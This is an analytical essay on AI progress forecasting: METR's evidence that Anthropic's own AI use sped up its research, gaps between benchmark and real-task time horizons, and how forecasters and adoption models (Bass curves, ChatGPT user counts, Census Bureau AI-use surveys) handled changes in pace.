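METR estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate is rough and carries a great deal of uncertainty. If it is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

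Timing complicates this explanation, because METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, just when its faster trend begins. If so, AI came to drive the acceleration only after the breakpoint. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, although their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. Hiring could be one such input. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors, and another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

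Employees' own estimates are far higher than 2. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised such a survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

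Code is a more objective measure, but interpreting it requires a model. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, suppose output is a geometric average in which code has a weight of one third and all other work two thirds. If the other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

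Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that much of that evidence allowed several interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

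METR has some independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR also initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on compute. Its change of mind after seeing confidential data gives outsiders some reason to update, but less than seeing the data would.

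### Does real work show the same pace?

Naam thinks that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do and how fast it improves. He relies on figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on those tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR-style horizons are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

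Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the benchmark-based estimates are three to four times too high.

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate the level of AI capability. In March 2026, METR's staff found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real ones: a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely limited and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. It also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

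An error in the level alone wouldn't affect the growth rate, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes such gaps. By the rule of thumb he cites, five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days. At that rate, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of a little under two years.

His stronger claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, he writes, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If so, adding a fixed delay would not be enough to correct the usual forecasts. But at the benchmark rate the horizon would double only about once in four months, so the claim depends on showing that a single doubling at one company failed to happen.

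OpenAI's mix of tasks can also change, because its researchers choose what to give a model, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. If the researchers trust a better model with vaguer or harder work of the same length, its success rate may not rise. Benchmark scores could also improve because developers train a model on similar problems, in which case OpenAI's data would be the better guide to its capability.

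METR and Naam may both be right. METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and Naam's data come from the kind of work where METR is least sure the finding holds. Neither shows how much fast improvement on checkable problems helps with research that is harder to check.

### Separating a change of slope from other causes

An analyst can test for a jump and a bend at the same time by putting both into one formula:

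score = a + b × time + J × (1 after date s, 0 before) + c × (time since s, 0 before)

Here b is the old slope, J is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope. For METR's time horizons, the formula is fitted to their logarithms. If c is clearly above zero with J in the formula, growth has sped up in a way that a single jump can't explain. The test works only with several models released after the date of the suspected change, because with one model, any combination of J and c that reaches its score fits equally well.

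When the test suite changes, analysts need a different check, which is to run the same models on both suites. METR's larger suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The two models came out 109 days apart, so the doubling time between them is 101 days on the old suite and 188 days on the new one. An analyst who took GPT-5's horizon from the old suite and Opus 4.5's from the new one would get 89 days, which is shorter than on either suite alone.

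An analyst can guard against a selective start date by calculating the growth rate from every plausible start and publishing all the results. METR did this in part by reporting three windows. Its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 may be too narrow if October 2025 looked like the right start date only because the later scores were high.

A total can grow at an increasing rate even when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that frontier AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company has revenue of 100 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold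 in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Plotting each company separately shows whether any of them has, and the same precaution makes sense for a capability frontier that passes from one developer to another.

The hardest test to manipulate is a forecast made before the next models come out. If Anthropic's scores keep rising by 29 points a year, they will be about 7 points higher in six months than if they return to the old rate of 15. A forecaster who records both forecasts now, along with the models and benchmarks that will be used to judge them, can't move the breakpoint later to suit the result.

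## How have forecasters of AI progress responded to changes of pace?

People who predicted AI benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, even though progress had sped up only months before they answered. They did much worse on revenue. In 2026 an expert panel's median forecast matched the old, slower pace, while one of the best-known forecasting groups moved its predicted dates by a year or more at a time. Few of these errors seem to come from extending a straight line through past data.

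### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

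The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests computer security, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. The last column shows the gain the median respondent expected divided by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
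|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely causes of this error in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their answers. Some respondents noted that the tasks were hard but didn't extend the benchmark's existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would bring more scrutiny. The second group may have judged the pace of progress correctly and been wrong only about what companies would report.

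Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some expected high scores because they thought companies trained models specifically for the benchmark, or that programming suited the new reasoning models. Others expected scores to follow an S-curve, climbing quickly towards a ceiling of about 90%. Progress did slow, but at a lower score than they expected. Epoch AI finds most of the forecasters' arguments sound and suspects that the error was partly due to chance.

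Forecasters responded strongly to a sudden jump in the best FrontierMath score. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised it from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The reviewer at Epoch AI, who had expected a score above 50%, attributes part of that error to o3. The comparison is a little unfair to the later forecasts, because the 25% came from OpenAI's own test and the final result came from Epoch AI's, on which o3 had scored only about 19%.

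### The revenue miss

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from $6.4 billion.

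Epoch AI attributes most of the forecast error to exceptionally fast growth of 4.8-fold over the year, but much of that growth continued existing trends. OpenAI started from about $5.5 billion and had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic started from about $0.9 billion and had been growing tenfold. Extending each company's trend separately gives a total of $25.5 billion to $31 billion. Respondents who applied one moderate growth rate to the total underestimated how much Anthropic would add.

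Respondents also understated their uncertainty about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on the five benchmarks, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% did on revenue. Everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, so one surprising result could make the whole group look overconfident.

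The forecasters, who were unusually worried about AI, underestimated its commercial growth but overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's long-range dates. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to that timing.

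### When there is no trend to extend

Some of the most important forecasts concern things AI can't yet do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI already performs at some basic level, but badly for other tasks. When every system scores near zero on a benchmark, there is no useful trend to extrapolate. A forecaster who relies on extrapolation will tend to assume that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better and more cheaply.

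Erdil's main example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it, or 4.6% of all work, would be worthwhile. Multiplying that by cost savings of about 15% gives the 0.7%. Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for a better version of existing chatbots, but objects that the share of work AI can affect will not stay fixed for ten years.

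Erdil also gives older examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, shortly before machine learning made that assumption obsolete. A 2016 table of AI's abilities in the *Harvard Business Review* left out programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil chose these cases to make his point, so we can't tell from them how often such forecasts fail. Most of the ten years in Acemoglu's forecast are also still ahead.

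Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain. Developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data that a brain needs to learn, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. If AI researchers have used up to 10^30 so far, and the number they will need is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between those figures, then a thousandfold increase in their total by 2030 would cover three of the 15, a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can use computing power more flexibly than evolution did. The method can anticipate abilities that no trend yet shows, but its answer depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^45, which nobody can test.

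The 2025 survey partly fits Erdil's argument. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which OpenAI then did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people without expert training. Cybench doesn't fit, because forecasters underestimated progress on it even though models could already solve a third of its tasks.

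### An expert panel keeps the old pace

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the longest 80% time horizon of any AI system at the end of the year. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The longest at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours.

That is a 2.27-fold increase, or 1.18 doublings, in about eight months, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months. If the 1.5-hour figure was already some months old, the implied doubling time was longer. Applying METR's three doubling times for the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon gives very different forecasts for the end of 2026.

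| Assumed doubling time | 80% horizon after eight months |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.5 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 hours |

The median forecast for December, 3.4 hours, almost exactly matches the oldest and slowest trend. On 8 May METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the forecast will be right only if the record rises by just another 10% in the remaining eight months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the same model's horizon off METR's chart as about 4 hours, which would already exceed the forecast.

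The experts' median forecast for a single date doesn't show whether they overlooked the acceleration. Someone who knew about the faster trend and expected it to weaken could have given the same answer, as could someone who added a fixed number of hours per month. The experts' reasoning, or their forecasts for several dates, would be better evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project allowed for faster-than-exponential growth from the start. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The accompanying forecast gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth in the time horizon and to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters cited METR's finding that growth had been faster since 2024 as partial support for the second curve.

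This curve starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, then 3.6, and so on. Adding up all the doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The assumption also makes the level AI has to reach matter less. One forecaster thought that AI would equal the best human programmers at a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while another required ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the curve passes those levels after about 29 and 37 months. With a constant 4.5-month doubling time, they would be 28 months apart instead of eight. According to Nguyen and Fithian's later analysis, 15 minutes also lies in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so the first doubling should have been unusually easy and poor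 evidence for the speed of later ones.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures with what had happened and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The number depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual measures varied even more. AI's boost to research work was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, but company revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. With more data in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

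The two forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The table shows how their medians changed. An Automated Coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace the company's entire research staff.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
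| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes halfway down, so the dates understate the revision. Replacing every researcher is harder than replacing programmers, yet the November forecast gives it an earlier date than the forecast from a few months before gave for replacing programmers.

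The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first revision to METR's larger task suite, which showed a faster trend than the old one, and to new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that continued this trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by just over six months. A sizeable part of his revision may therefore reflect his changed view of the horizon needed, and the rest the faster measured pace.

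By August, the group had less confidence in basing its dates on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added methods based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their preferred method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help. For an uplift of 1.5 this quantity is 0.5, and when it doubles to 1, the uplift is 2. Adding these methods made the medians only slightly earlier.

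### The November revision

METR's investigation of Anthropic then moved the dates much further. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. Under the August model, that outcome had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. On this measure, actual progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

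Lifland and colleagues projected the new data in several ways. One projection extended the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, without further acceleration, and gave a date of July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Other extrapolations, based on employees' reports of their own productivity and on the share of research that AI carries out, gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

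The agreement between these methods counts for less because most of the new evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The last method also selects futures using a figure that METR considers very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up at both ends of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI alone would account for a speed-up of between 1.24 and 2.6 times. A forecast that treats the middle of this range as known will understate the uncertainty in its date. Lifland and colleagues, who published five days after METR, warned that their modelling might contain errors and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed.

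Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had also not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration openly. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Waiting for an outside investigation was still defensible, since Anthropic was judging itself and outsiders couldn't see its data. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now revised their forecasts too much. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

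The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026. This could mean that it updates too slowly, as economists do with growth forecasts, but even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### Why some Metaculus dates moved later

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, some median dates for advanced AI moved later over the same period. This doesn't necessarily mean forecasters there saw progress slowing.

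If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is 6.6 years. If a year passes without the event and the yearly chance stays the same, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later. A date that moves only three months later over a year therefore means the expected wait has shortened by nine months. The AI Futures Project's change looks even larger when comparing waits instead of dates. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was about four years away in December 2025 and little more than two years away a few months later.

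Metaculus and the AI Futures Project also forecast different events. One of the main Metaculus questions requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Faster progress in programming wouldn't necessarily bring such a system much sooner, but it directly affects when AI can replace programmers, which the AI Futures Project forecasts.

### Which mistakes are documented?

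The evidence that forecasters ignored a trend altogether is clearest for Cybench, but it comes from the minority of respondents who gave reasons. Erdil's historical cases add a few influential forecasts that assumed AI's abilities would stay much as they were. The revenue forecasts are harder to classify, because respondents projected continued growth but at a lower rate than the two main companies' own trends implied.

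The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best candidate for a forecast that extended an old trend unchanged after a break, because its median closely fits the 196-day doubling time. Without the panel's reasons, though, the forecast could equally reflect an expectation that the newer trend would slow. The clearest example of predicting a slowdown too early is the sigmoid fitted to METR's data in February 2026, which the next models' results contradicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to hold back progress, before counting any help from AI. METR's findings don't refute that expectation, since the help from AI may have outweighed the slowdown.

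*AI 2027* made a different mistake by predicting an acceleration too early, at least in its first year. Whether it is still too fast depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI can complete. His comparison uses tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give AI, whereas the scenario's chart used METR-style tasks. *AI 2027* had warned that the two could differ greatly.

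Such differences in definition make it hard to score even a precise forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Its prediction for the 90% horizon on the same tasks is only hours or days. A forecaster who is right about these tasks could still be very wrong about METR's. The survey questions for 2025 had similar problems. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks that July, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings before anyone could score the forecasts for it.

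The number of resolved forecasts is also small. The 2025 survey provides five benchmark results, two other numerical results and three risk ratings, all from the same year and from respondents who mostly expected fast progress. One unusually strong or weak year could make that whole group look too cautious or too bold. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 and later cannot be checked yet, and its November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments slow it, a missed date would be weak evidence of whether the forecasters had judged the underlying pace correctly.

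## What happens to AI adoption forecasts when growth slows?

Adoption growth eventually slows because every product runs out of new users, but it is hard to predict when. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's user numbers rose more slowly than even a straight-line projection implied, while AI adoption among US firms accelerated soon after commentators had announced a slowdown.

### The Bass model

The standard model of how a new product spreads comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables. Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product. In each period, a remaining non-user adopts with probability p + qF. The constant p is the chance of adopting without any influence from other users, for example because of advertising. The constant q measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones. Multiplying this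 chance by the share of people who have not yet adopted gives the growth of F:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Starting from F = 0, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

The table uses a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.4 per year.

| Already adopted, F | Chance that a non-user adopts | Non-users left | New adopters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 13% | 75% | 9.8% |
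| 50% | 23% | 50% | 11.5% |
| 75% | 33% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 41% | 5% | 2.1% |

Each remaining person's chance of adopting keeps rising, but fewer people are left to adopt. New adoption therefore rises at first and then falls as the pool shrinks, so total adoption follows an S-curve. New adoption peaks when F reaches (q − p)/(2q), which is 46% here, about six years after launch. If p is zero and a few people already use the product, the model is the logistic curve.

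The analyst forecasts the number of users by multiplying F by a ceiling m, the number of people who will ever adopt. The model assumes that m is fixed and that nobody stops using the product. Both assumptions may not hold for AI products, because a better AI model may attract people who had no use for the old one, and weekly users can leave.

### Ceilings that follow the data

An analyst usually has to estimate the ceiling, m, along with p and q. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined why published estimates of the ceiling so often lie close to the latest observation. They refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as more data came in. On average, when the observed number of adopters was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher and the estimate of q about 10% lower. If that pattern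 held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%, and a forecaster who had relied on the earlier estimate would have expected saturation too soon.

The same thing happened in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from noise. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, observations were fewer, or adoption was further from its ceiling.

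These errors are hard to notice because they offset one another. The next table compares the earlier curve, which has a ceiling of 100 users, with one that has exactly those errors: a ceiling of 80, a p of 0.024 and a q of 0.52.

| Users so far | New users per year, true curve | New users per year, biased curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
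| 60 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 7.0 | 0 |

Between 10 and 40 users, the two curves differ by at most about 5%, which ordinary noise could easily hide. By 80 users, one forecaster expects growth to have stopped, while the other expects seven new users a year.

When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible by adding free parameters for six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more. They concluded that the errors were large enough to make long-term forecasts from such models problematic. A 2002 reply, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of the drift depends on the skew of the adoption curve. When the curve had a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as data accumulated, so early fits had put it too high.

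### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has published weekly user numbers for ChatGPT at irregular intervals since 2023. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 800 million for OpenAI's developer conference in early October. That is an increase of 300 million, or 60%, in 27 weeks. The table extrapolates this growth in two ways and compares the results with later figures, all in billions.

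| Date | Reported | Straight line | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Late July 2026 | Just under 1 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| Early December 2026 | Over 1.2 | 1.47 | 2.28 |

For late September, the straight-line forecast was 14% too high and the forecast from a constant growth rate was 62% too high. A forecast of no change, 800 million, was closer than the constant-rate forecast. Someone who counted March to October as seven months would have projected about 1.3 billion a year later with a straight line and 1.8 billion with a constant rate, which would make both methods look more accurate than they were.

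The comparison is fair only if all the figures count the same thing. OpenAI (2025) described the 800 million as weekly ChatGPT users. For September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) uses the vaguer phrase "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use only its other products. But Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the same event that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. The figures for March, October and the following September therefore probably cover the same product.

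Two figures from the summer of 2026 don't belong in the series. In June, OpenAI was reporting one billion monthly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), but monthly users include people who don't use ChatGPT every week. In August, OpenAI announced more than one billion "active users" of its models, according to CTV News, but didn't specify whether they were weekly users or whether they used ChatGPT.

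The straight line's fairly good result in September was also partly luck. In late July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, a level OpenAI had aimed to reach seven months earlier. At that point the straight line was about 27% too high. The number then jumped, and in early November Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) quoted Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as saying that ChatGPT had added about 200 million weekly users in two months. An analyst checking the forecast would have seen a steep slowdown in July but growth not far below the old line in September.

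OpenAI's missed target also suggests that the company expected ChatGPT's growth rate to stay constant. A constant rate from October would have brought ChatGPT to 0.99 billion users by the end of 2025, almost exactly the target, while straight-line growth would have brought it to 0.94 billion.

A forecast with a fitted ceiling would have erred in the opposite direction, by being too low. In late February 2026, an analyst could have fitted a logistic curve to ChatGPT's figures of 500, 800 and 900 million and got a ceiling of about 950 million. That was only 6% above the latest figure, and ChatGPT was far past it seven months later. OpenAI had said "more than" 900 million. If the true number was 920 million, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about one billion, so raising one observation by 2% raises the ceiling by 5%.

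### The dip among large firms

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The original question was whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that the share of firms using AI was 3.7% in September 2023, 5.7% in December 2024 and 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025. It describes these as figures for large firms, but they appear to be for all firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, over the year to September 2025, with a slowdown in the second quarter. This implies a share of about 9.6% in September 2025.

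Among firms with more than 250 employees, the AI adoption rate, averaged over six surveys, fell from a peak of 14% to 12% by late summer 2025. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the data were starting to show a slowdown at large companies. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* also cites the finance professor Arpit Gupta, who concluded from Apollo's chart that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered". Holmes's *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* reported a recent fall in AI use across American businesses.

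The evidence was too thin for such conclusions. The survey received about 20,000 responses at a time in late 2025, and by Allen's figures only 2.2% of them, or about 440, came from firms of that size. If we ignore the survey's weighting, the sampling error of a six-survey average is about 0.7 points, and two averages with no surveys in common would differ by two points or more about 3% of the time by chance. A chance fall was more likely than that here because commentators chose the peak as their starting point after seeing the data. In a separate survey of workers, the share using generative AI at work rose instead, reaching 41% in November 2025 after its strongest quarterly growth since that survey began asking about it in August 2024.

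Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, updated the Apollo chart a year later. By then the Census Bureau had broadened its question, and the share of large firms answering yes rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October. Nobody can tell whether the share would also have recovered under the old question, but a rise of ten points in about eight months is hard to reconcile with a lasting retreat from AI.

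### A new question and a higher level

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking each firm whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The share of all firms reporting AI use rose to 17.3%, mostly because of the new wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some firms had answered no because they didn't see themselves as producing goods or services. Others had answered no at first although they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

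To build one long series, an analyst has to splice the two together, and the growth rate depends on the method. The table converts the 3.7% of September 2023 to the new scale in three ways and compares each result with the 24.6% of early October 2026. All three methods assume that the whole difference between 9.6% and 17.3% came from the wording.

| Method | September 2023 on the new scale | Growth to October 2026 |
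|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.80 | 6.7% | 3.7-fold |
| Multiply the odds by 1.97 | 7.0% | 3.5-fold |
| Add 7.7 points | 11.4% | 2.2-fold |

The assumption is also slightly wrong, because firms kept adopting AI between the last old survey and the first new one. Two more months of growth at 68% a year would have raised the old share from 9.6% to about 10.5% and lowered the multiplier from 1.80 to 1.65. The multiplier also varies by industry. Allen found that the reported share jumped by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Joining the two series reliably would require a period in which comparable firms answered both questions.

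It is safer to leave a gap between the old and new series, as Willison's chart does, and measure growth within each. The old series grew by 68% in its last year, and the new one grew at about 49% a year from November 2025 to early October 2026. Some slowing is expected as the share rises, because it cannot exceed 100%. On the log-odds scale, where a logistic curve is straight, the annual increases were much closer, at 0.56 and 0.50. This comparison is still rough because the two questions cover different uses of AI.

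Growth within the new series was speeding up. In May 2026, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) described overall use since December as hovering between 17% and 20%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every survey since the change. Averaging six consecutive surveys reduces the noise and covers 12 weeks, which is how often the Bureau surveys the same group of firms.

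| Surveys ending | Average share | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November – 25 January | 17.9% | |
| 8 February – 19 April | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| 3 May – 12 July | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| 26 July – 4 October | 23.3% | 2.5 |

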